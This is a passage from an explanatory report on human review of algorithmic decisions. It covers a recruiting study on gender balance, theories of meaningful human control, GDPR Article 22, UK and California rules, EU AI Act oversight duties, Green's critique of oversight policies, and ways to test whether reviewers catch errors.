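*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. It measures gender balance by dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means the shares are equal. The system in the hiring example has a ratio of 0.80 because it recommends 40% of group B and 50% of group A.

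| Candidates | Ratio of women's share to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top suggestions, all vacancies | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the suggestions | 0.854 |
| – chosen from the suggestions | 0.791 |
| – found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions produced the most balanced lists, and the paper concludes that people and AI together do better than either alone. The evidence that they do better than the AI alone is fairly good. On the vacancies where recruiters looked at the suggestions, the AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.710, while the people recruiters chose from the suggestions had a ratio of 0.791.

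The evidence that the AI helps recruiters is weaker. Recruiters chose whether to look at the suggestions for each vacancy, partly based on its difficulty and industry, so the vacancies where they looked differed from those where they did not. The AI's own top picks had a ratio of 0.710 where recruiters looked and about 0.68 (a rough calculation from the published averages) where they did not. The AI's picks were therefore more balanced by about 0.03 on the vacancies where recruiters looked, before recruiters did anything, and the difference in the final lists was only about 0.04.

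A ratio below 1 does not prove bias, because the calculation compares everyone in the database, not only people qualified for each job. If most vacancies were for electricians and most electricians were men, an unbiased recruiter would contact more men. Jobindex also does not know which candidates employers hired.

Jobindex hid names, photos and gender, so the recruiters could not simply have picked women to even out the numbers, although a CV may still contain clues. The ratio rose with the attention candidates received. On vacancies where recruiters looked at the suggestions, it was 0.734 for all the candidates they saw, 0.783 for those whose details they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted. Perhaps recruiters found qualified women whom the AI had ranked too low when they read more closely. The paper also suggests that busy periods, when recruiters have to work faster, explain some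 of the month-to-month variation, but it does not test this.

Vacancies with more balanced lists got a slightly higher share of positive replies from candidates. Differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in balance, perhaps because the recruiters all used the same search software. In Kentucky, by contrast, differences between judges accounted for most of the racial gap in the recommendation's effect.

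### Conditions in the successes and failures

No study changed these reviewers' working conditions one at a time, so the comparison can only suggest which of them matter.

| Reviewers | Independent information | Freedom to depart from the system | Feedback or pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky judges | Short account by phone | Override with a few words | Blame if a released defendant offends | More leniency, but less for Black defendants |
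| Allegheny County workers | Caller's allegations and family records | Override, with a supervisor's approval at the highest scores | Risk of missing a child in danger | Followed wrong scores less often, smaller racial gap |
| Dutch officials | Family's file, but no reason for the flag | Could examine the case, but not the flag | Political pressure to find fraud | Did not correct the bias in who was flagged |
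| Jobindex recruiters | CVs and their own search | Could ignore the suggestions | Replies from candidates | More balanced lists than the AI's |

Independent information has the strongest support as an aid to human review. Allegheny County's workers had heard the call, and Jobindex's recruiters could find candidates whom the AI had not suggested. The best judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study also seemed to use facts that the algorithm lacked. The Dutch officials had a file too, but it did not show why the family had been selected, which was what they most needed to know. A reviewer may therefore need information about both the person and the system's reasons.

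Reviewers need discretion to correct a system, but they can also make things worse with it. Child welfare workers used their discretion to narrow a racial gap, while Kentucky's judges widened one. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better if they had overridden the system less often. An employer therefore has to find out which reviewers' overrides help before deciding how much discretion to give them.

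There is little evidence on how the time spent on each case affects human review. Jobindex's lists became more balanced with closer attention, but Kentucky's judges and the recruiters differed in so many other ways that the time they spent per case cannot explain their results.

Feedback and incentives may explain more. Judges hear about it when a defendant they released commits a violent crime, but they don't find out whether someone they jailed would have been harmless. This gives them a reason to be harsh that is unrelated to accuracy, and it may be why their decisions changed when they could put some of the blame on a recommendation. The students in Luong and colleagues' loan experiment had no such reason, because they learned about both kinds of mistake.

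## What makes human control meaningful

The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefit applications could not see why the model had flagged a family. They lacked what philosophers and campaigners call meaningful human control, which means that people can understand, influence and answer for what a system does, rather than just being formally present. Most people who write about automated decisions favour it but disagree about what it requires.

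### From weapons to civilian software

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on such weapons. One worry was that if a weapon of this kind killed the wrong people, nobody would be responsible. Researchers have since applied the phrase to automated vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation, but according to Liu and Xu it still has no universally accepted definition.

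The UN talks have not settled the matter. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this at a conference that ended on 21 November 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. The states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

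The expert group's December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), avoids the word "meaningful" and refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Austria and Belgium would have preferred "meaningful", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) argues that the substance matters more than the term, and objects that the draft does not clearly ban weapons that lack such control. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. In another UN transcript, Turkey's delegate insists that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

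Much of the control that the December draft calls for is exercised before an attack. The draft says states should limit a weapon's types of target, where and for how long it can operate, and how many attacks it can make by itself. They should also make sure that it cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention, and that someone can deactivate it in time. Article 36 (2025) counts predictability and reliability among the core elements of meaningful control. In this debate, meaningful control has always covered how people design and restrict a system as well as whether someone approves each action.

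The draft also asks states to prevent automation bias as far as possible. In a statement to the talks, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) had warned that people defer more to machines as the machines become more autonomous, so human control could become "nominal". A recruiter who confirms every recommendation has nominal control in this sense.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory of what makes control meaningful. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it came from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this account to the whole system of software and the people who design and use it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti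 and colleagues, 2021) sets out the two resulting conditions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with temperature but not humidity. A hiring system tracks ability if its recommendations change when an applicant's ability changes, but not when only their group does. The software in the hiring example does not track ability, because it rejects qualified applicants from group B more often than those from group A.

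The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour and possible effects trace back to at least one person who designs or interacts with it and has a proper moral and technical understanding of it. An ordinary company can find this hard to meet when it uses software to score job applicants. The recruiter does not know what produced a score. The developer knows, but may never have thought about this vacancy, and the manager who bought the software may understand the job but not the software. If one person has to understand both the job and the software, it is not enough for each of these three people to understand a part.

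A system can meet either condition without the other. Suppose the developer knows that the software underrates group B, understands how this affects applicants and sells it anyway. Its decisions trace back to someone who understood them, but the system does not track the right reasons. Or suppose an employer installs software that happens to treat everyone fairly, and nobody involved knows why. That system tracks the right reasons for now, but if it stopped doing so, nobody would be able to understand what had gone wrong.

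### Four properties to design for

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues thought these conditions were too abstract for engineers, so they used them to derive four properties that are more practical. One of their examples is an imaginary hiring system that scores recorded video interviews on facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. It learned from current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the applicants get an explanation of the scores.

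The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain" describing the situations in which it can work and in which people ought to use it. Makers of automated vehicles already specify the roads and conditions their vehicles can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the moral question. For the video system, that might be whether software should judge people's facial expressions at all, even if doing so predicts performance. They accept that people will disagree about such boundaries and that the answer may be not to use AI.

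People and software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. An employer who asks for "teamwork" may want someone who helps colleagues, but if the people with good reviews in the training data smiled a lot, the software's teamwork score may mostly measure smiling.

Next, people should have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

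People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. A manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs the software's list breaks this rule, because the manager has more authority than they can use in practice.

Finally, there should be explicit links between what the AI does and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Whoever sets the pass mark should know at the time that it will exclude people. If the outcome turns out to be unfair, an investigator should be able to find out who set the pass mark and who chose the training data. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but they want tracing to be something people can inspect.

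Researchers from several disciplines developed the properties through structured brainstorming. The properties are plausible design goals, but the paper does not test whether systems that have them make fairer decisions.

### How a recruiter can fail in four ways

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system. Sterz and colleagues argue that the person overseeing it needs causal power, access to relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The recruiter in the hiring example could lack any one of these while having the other three.

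Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose the recruiter recognises many of the 70 qualified people from group B whom the system rejected, and marks them for interview. Before the invitations go out, the software sorts everyone by score again and invites the same 450 people. Sterz and colleagues would call the recruiter's option to mark people for interview a pseudo-option, because it only seems to influence the result. Causal power does not always require a veto over each file, though. For software that assesses university applications, they think it might be enough if the person can disregard its output and report problems to the provider.

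Access to relevant knowledge requires the recruiter to know enough about the situation to see what needs correcting and how. Now suppose the button works, but the screen shows only the score and a software-written summary that leaves out a qualification the job requires. Of the 300 people rejected from group B, 70 are qualified and 230 are not, but the recruiter cannot tell which are which.

Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out. A recruiter who hasn't slept may read a file, see that the rejection is wrong and intend to overrule it, but press "confirm" out of habit. More often, an exhausted or bored person stops reading properly and so loses knowledge as well. Sterz and colleagues recognise that the conditions overlap in this way.

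Fitting intentions are those the role requires, which here means wanting to reduce the risk of unfair decisions while giving proper weight to other interests. A prejudiced recruiter would lack them, and a conscientious one with conflicting duties might too. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If the employer judges recruiters by the average score of the people they invite, recruiters have a reason not to invite the 70, because biased software has given those people low scores.

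On this theory, someone with causal power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the job, and someone who also has fitting intentions is effective at it. A recruiter whose button does nothing lacks causal power and so is not responsible. A recruiter who knowingly leaves qualified people out to protect their own figures lacks fitting intentions but is still responsible, and the manager who set the target may share that responsibility.

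The theory is better for diagnosing failures than for predicting them. Sterz and colleagues count a person's knowledge as sufficient if it is enough to achieve their relevant objectives. If a recruiter misses an error because they knew too little, it is clear in hindsight that their knowledge was insufficient, but an employer can't use that standard to decide beforehand how much information to provide. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague so that the theory can apply to both a factory robot and a welfare claim.

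### Meaningful and effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms, while the EDPS defines them separately. Under the EDPS definitions, oversight is meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and is not just a formality. Oversight is effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer.

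The two definitions overlap because improving decisions is itself an effect. The distinction is more useful if "meaningful" describes the role and "effective" describes the results. A recruiter might have enough time, information and authority and still catch few of the software's errors, because qualified and unqualified applicants look similar on paper. That oversight would be meaningful in this narrower sense, but not effective. The employer would need to improve the software, because giving the recruiter more authority would not help.

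The EDPS also lists assumptions about human oversight that it considers false or unreliable. Several correspond to conditions that Sterz and colleagues describe.

| Condition | Doubtful assumption | Example from the EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Operators have the authority to decide | The regulator's outside advisers had no power to change how an algorithm set British exam grades in 2020 |
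| Knowledge | Operators know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country reportedly lacked training to interpret scores for the risk of partner violence |
| Self-control | Operators are able to do the task | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching a television show when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Fitting intentions | Operators want what their role requires | Targets for issuing debt notices discouraged Robodebt staff from checking them |

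The EDPS also doubts that explanations of a system's output give people the knowledge they need. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with an easy-to-follow explanation. An explanation can make a recommendation more convincing without helping people judge whether it is right.

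### Whose reasons should the system track?

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons, but employers and applicants may disagree about which reasons are relevant. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention that an employer may want to reduce discrimination or attract more applicants, while applicants may care about how they present themselves. They recommend involving everyone affected in setting the system's boundaries. This is sensible, but it does not determine who should prevail when people still disagree.

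The British medical school's program appears to have tracked its selectors' preferences well, and the problem was that those preferences were prejudiced. Defenders of the theory can reply that prejudice is not a moral reason, so the program tracked the wrong thing. But then somebody has to decide which reasons are moral before anyone can tell whether a system tracks them. This is especially hard when both sides have a good case, as they may when equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates. The theory gives no reason to prefer either standard, so an employer has to choose one on other grounds.

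### Control without a live reviewer

Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to review each case. Suppose a manager writes a rule that invites every applicant who holds the licence a job legally requires, and nobody else. The rule responds to a good reason, and its results trace back to a manager who understands it. Liu and Xu similarly argue that people can remain accountable without constant operational control. A reviewer could make tracking worse, as the German professionals in the JRC experiment did when they overrode a fair system in favour of German applicants.

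The best argument for a live reviewer is that nobody can foresee every relevant reason. An applicant may have a foreign licence that is legally equivalent, and a person could recognise this even though the manager never thought of it. A system could instead pass unusual cases to a person, but the EDPS warns against assuming that it will, because many systems cannot detect cases they are unable to handle. The EDPS suggests that software for welfare claims should alert an official when, for instance, income records conflict with what the claimant declared. This works for complications that the designers anticipated, but the foreign licence might still go unnoticed.

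### Can anyone observe these conditions?

Some parts of these theories are easy to check. An employer can test causal power by overriding the system on some made-up applications and seeing whether the invitations go out. The employer can also have the software score the same application twice, changing only the name, to test whether it responds to something it should ignore. Testing the whole system is harder because it includes the recruiter, who may recognise the application the second time. This kind of test also covers only the features that somebody thought to change.

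Tracing is harder to observe, because a log can show that a recruiter approved a rejection at 10:42 but not whether they understood it. An employer could ask the recruiter to explain a sample of decisions, though people can give reasons afterwards that had nothing to do with what they did. Intentions are even harder to observe, so it may be more practical to examine the targets and incentives that shape them. An auditor who could observe all of this would still have to decide how much understanding is enough.

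### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

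Elish's argument applies especially to people who have to take over suddenly. The EDPS quotes her view that humans are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute, which she illustrates with an Air France crash. The recruiter has a similar problem, but it develops more slowly. If the rejected applicants from group B complain, the employer can truthfully say that a trained recruiter confirmed every decision. But the employer also chose the software, set the workload of 50 files a day and provided no figures by group.

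People in this position can still be at fault. In the Uber case, the driver was watching a show on her phone instead of the road. According to the EDPS, American investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, and that Uber's design did not do enough to ensure she was paying attention. An investigation of the driver alone would have left that design unchanged.

Better records can still allow this kind of scapegoating, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against. A log that contains only the recruiter's name beside each rejection makes the recruiter easier to blame. The log would also have to show who made earlier decisions, such as setting the pass mark and deciding how long each review should take, so that responsibility can match authority, as their rule requires.

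### Reasons for human review other than accuracy

People defend human review on grounds other than accuracy, so evidence that reviewers make mistakes does not settle whether to have reviewers. Sterz and colleagues focus on reducing risk but accept that oversight can have other aims, such as accountability and human autonomy.

One argument, based on dignity, is that a decision that seriously affects someone should come from a person who can appreciate what it means for them, even if software would be more accurate. Human Rights Watch similarly counts the loss of human dignity among the risks of autonomous weapons systems that target people. It is less clear how far this argument extends to job applications. Having nobody read your application may be insulting, but an applicant from group B could reasonably prefer a fair decision by software to an unfair one by a person. The argument also requires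 the reviewer to pay attention, because confirming a rejection without opening the file shows the applicant no more respect than leaving the decision to software.

Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, is a stronger reason in ordinary cases. The EDPS holds that people need explanations that let them understand and challenge an automated decision. To use such an explanation, a rejected applicant needs someone who will listen to new facts and can change the result. This supports human review of appeals, which does not require a person to approve every file beforehand. If 10% of the 550 people rejected each month appealed, a recruiter who handled only appeals would have almost three hours for each, compared with under ten minutes per file now.

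But appeals would leave most of the errors uncorrected. If the 95 qualified people whom the system rejects each month appealed at the same 10% rate and every appeal succeeded, only about 10 of them would get an interview. Qualified people might appeal more often than others, but many would not know they had a reason to. As the EDPS notes, people are not always aware that an automated system has made a decision about them.

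Accountability does not always require a reviewer. An employer could make a senior manager answer for the system's results and give that manager the power to change or withdraw the system. It would be better to hold that manager responsible than a recruiter who controls neither the software nor the workload. A rejected applicant may still want someone to explain their own case. A recruiter who had judged the case properly could do that, but one who had only confirmed the score would have to guess at the reasons.

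## What the law requires of a human reviewer

In the EU, the main rule on automated decisions about people is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

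### How a token human could avoid Article 22

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer whose recruiter confirms every recommendation can argue that the software did not decide alone and the article does not apply. Green notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that, on a literal reading, any nominal human involvement is enough to avoid the article, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing.

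*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) reports that 2018 guidance from the EU's data protection authorities required human review to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision". Some guidance also treats very frequent agreement with a system as a sign that its decisions are really automated. This is a poor test because a recruiter with an accurate system ought to agree with it often, and even a few overrides can create a selection gap.

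In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a related problem, in which one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that its customers made the decisions.

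The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If SCHUFA had been right, applicants could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency had not made the decision.

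The same reasoning could apply to an employer that buys scores from an outside company and almost always follows them, even if a recruiter confirms each one. Corrêa and colleagues read the judgment as requiring human involvement that is significant and can influence the outcome. This reading is reasonable, but the Court did not define how much reliance is too much. A high agreement rate does not by itself show reliance, since judges in Wisconsin mostly agreed with the risk recommendation even when they had not seen it.

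In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are lawful. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The EU's July 2026 changes to its AI law did not include this amendment.

### The British and Californian tests

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

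Whether a decision is solely automated matters less in Britain than in the EU. British law allows most such decisions, provided that the organisation informs the person affected and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law is stricter about decisions that use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health.

California's privacy regulator adopted a more specific test in 2025. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. They don't apply to a business if its reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the rules will have to tell people about the technology before using it, explain on request how they used it and, in many cases,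 let people opt out.

The recruiter in the hiring example would fail California's test if they confirmed rejections without opening the CVs, or if nobody had explained the scores to them. The recruiter would probably pass if they had some training, looked properly at each file and had a working override button. They could still miss the 10-point selection gap, because the test does not require anyone to compare groups. The outcome of the British test is harder to predict, because a recruiter who reads each CV but usually accepts the score is involved in the decision, but the decision also rests heavily on profiling.

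### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems whether or not a person makes the final decision, which avoids the problem of the token human. The European Commission's overview of the *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines confirm that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category.

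The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops or sells the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds its own AI agent to sift CVs, or puts its brand on another company's high-risk system, becomes a provider too.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The European Commission's page on *Article 14* lists what the reviewer must be able to do, and the table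 shows how a reviewer could fall short on each ability in the hiring example.

| What the reviewer must be able to do | How this could fail in the hiring example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | The recruiter has no figures for groups A and B |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter knows about it but has under ten minutes per file |
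| Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows a score but not what produced it |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The employer judges recruiters by the average score of the people they invite |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Only the recruiter's manager can suspend the software |

Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It leaves deployers free to organise the work, and neither article limits how many files a person may review in a day.

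Corrêa and colleagues criticise this division of labour. The provider chooses most of the oversight measures but may know little about the workplace where people will use the system, while the deployer, who knows the workplace, mostly carries out what the provider has specified. Providers must monitor their systems after selling them, so they may learn about problems then, but the Act does not explicitly require the two to work out suitable measures together before use begins. The software company might therefore design its screen for a recruiter who reads ten files a day and never learn that this recruiter reads 50.

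The duty concerning automation bias is also limited. Providers have to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of the bias, but neither providers nor deployers have to show that reviewers become less prone to it. Awareness may not help much. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. In the survey of software developers, those who knew about security incidents were no more careful than the rest.

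Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the duty will be hard to enforce and that, by focusing on providers, it does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer sets the workload and the targets.

### The timetable, guidelines and standards

These duties do not apply yet. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027, citing the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms the new date.

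The amendments leave Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but soften a separate duty on staff knowledge. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Deployers must still choose trained and competent people to oversee high-risk systems.

Some systems may remain exempt for much longer. A high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. This exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so an employer could buy screening software in 2028 and not have to comply with Article 26 if the developer had sold the same version before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

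Companies also lack detailed guidance on what good oversight looks like. In May 2026, the Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and invited comments until 23 June. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that the draft explains only which systems are high-risk and that guidance on how to comply is still to come. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to cover Articles 14 and 26 in later guidelines but sets no deadline for that part.

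Technical standards could fill in the details. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU formally publishes them. If a company follows one, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, the only harmonised standard they had published for the AI Act covered quality management, not human oversight. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

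### Green's case against relying on human oversight

All these laws are based on the assumption that a suitable person, given enough information and authority, will improve automated decisions. Ben Green, who ran the experiments on defendants' risk scores with Chen, thinks this assumption is mostly wrong. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

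Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial cases, because a judge or official already makes the final decision in those cases. A right to human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it. Discretion lets people correct errors, but they often override good recommendations and follow bad ones.

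Under policies that require meaningful involvement, reviewers are generally expected to be able to override the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that many reviewers can already override systems and often do it badly. Explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and a score can change how much weight people give different considerations without their noticing. In some experiments, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight than people who saw none.

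Green's other objection is that requiring human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough for that purpose. By relying on judges' discretion, the court approved the use of the score without deciding whether it was good enough.

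Requiring oversight can also shift blame onto the reviewer. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen to use a system with that error rate.

Green thinks this problem would remain even if reviewers caught every mistake. A more accurate version would not satisfy someone who believes the police should not use face recognition at all, and good human review would make it harder to argue for a ban.

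### Evidence and approval before use

Green proposes that government agencies justify a system before they use it for high-stakes decisions. An agency would first rule out uses that are unacceptable no matter how accurate the system is. It would then consider how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the system is for that decision. If the decision requires a lot of judgment and the system is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. If the decision requires little judgment and the system is trustworthy, the system could make most of the decisions. In the remaining cases, people would decide alone unless research showed that the system improved their decisions.

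An agency that planned to combine people and software would have to test the two together. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public, then testing the professionals who would do the job. If the results were good enough, the agency could introduce the system, but it would have to keep monitoring how people used it, for example by checking their overrides for racial differences.

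The agency would then publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is a 2018 rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council first receives a public report and discusses it at an open meeting. State and federal agencies could publish their plans, invite comments and explain how they responded.

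This would put responsibility on the people who choose the system, but an elected council might approve a system that harms a minority because most voters expect to benefit. Political pressure to find fraud contributed to the Dutch childcare scandal. Green's ban on unacceptable uses is meant to prevent such outcomes, but somebody still has to decide which uses are unacceptable.

Making human decisions the default also assumes that they are safe. The British medical school's selectors were prejudiced before the school had a computer program. An agency that waits for proof that a new system helps may keep making unfair decisions, so it ought to test its existing process to the same standard.

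### Do reviewers do better than Green suggests?

Some reviewers do correct errors in practice. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's mistakes. In research published after his paper, judges' overrides in Wisconsin seem to have helped on balance, and recruiters at Jobindex chose more gender-balanced groups than the AI's top suggestions.

This field evidence weakens Green's general pessimism about whether people can oversee algorithms, but it supports his case for testing reviewers before relying on them. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so the evidence does not justify a law that assumes every reviewer can oversee one.

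His claim that oversight legitimises bad systems is harder to assess. *Loomis* and Detroit illustrate it well, but they do not show how often agencies would reject a system if they could not promise human review. A duty to provide oversight can also help people challenge a system. If the employer in the hiring example had to give its recruiter enough time and information, a regulator could object to a workload of 50 files a day.

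### Can anyone test compliance?

An inspector can easily check whether an employer has appointed and trained a reviewer, but it is much harder to establish that the reviewer can recognise and correct a wrong recommendation. Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that procedures are a poor proxy for this ability, and that the ability tends to decline when the system is good. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but studies of automation bias support the first point. In one study that Bauer cites, 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

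In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two methods. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the employer has told reviewers about automation bias, trained them and given them a stop button. Researchers could instead observe reviewers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

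The checklist costs little, but the recruiter in the hiring example could pass it and still confirm all 1,000 recommendations. Observing reviewers gives direct evidence but requires people who know how to design such studies. The results may not apply to another workplace, and an employer may have to repeat the test when the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a practical test if the results are unclear. This would save money, but the recruiter would clearly pass the checklist, so no practical test would follow. It may be better to require practical tests wherever mistakes could do serious harm, even if the reviewer passes the checklist.

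A practical test also needs a correct answer to compare the reviewer's decision with. To test for individual errors, an employer could invent applications from clearly qualified candidates. To test for fairness, the tester has to choose between standards that can conflict, such as equal selection rates and equal error rates. The AI Act does not specify which standard to use or what share of errors a reviewer has to catch. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant and companies could justify after the fact whatever they had done.

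Dividing the duties between provider and deployer creates another difficulty. Suppose the software company shows that recruiters who review 10 files a day catch most of the planted errors. The employer then gives its recruiter 50 files a day, and the recruiter catches few errors. The company's test was accurate, and the employer can point out that it bought software with proven oversight features and trained its recruiter to use them. A regulator would discover the failure only by testing the recruiter at the employer's workload.

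## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors and rely on the system appropriately

A test of reviewers has to count both how many of the system's errors they overrule and how often they overrule the system when it is right. If it counted only the errors, a recruiter who overruled every recommendation would get a perfect score. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, combines the two counts. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight by treating the system's errors as the signal the reviewer has to detect.

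### Sensitivity and criterion

Overriding a wrong recommendation is a hit, accepting a wrong one is a miss, and overriding a correct one is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides.

The theory assumes that each case leaves the reviewer with an impression of how doubtful the recommendation is. Wrong recommendations seem more doubtful on average, but some of them look fine, and some right ones look suspicious. If the impressions from right and wrong recommendations form two bell curves of equal width, two numbers describe the reviewer:

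d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

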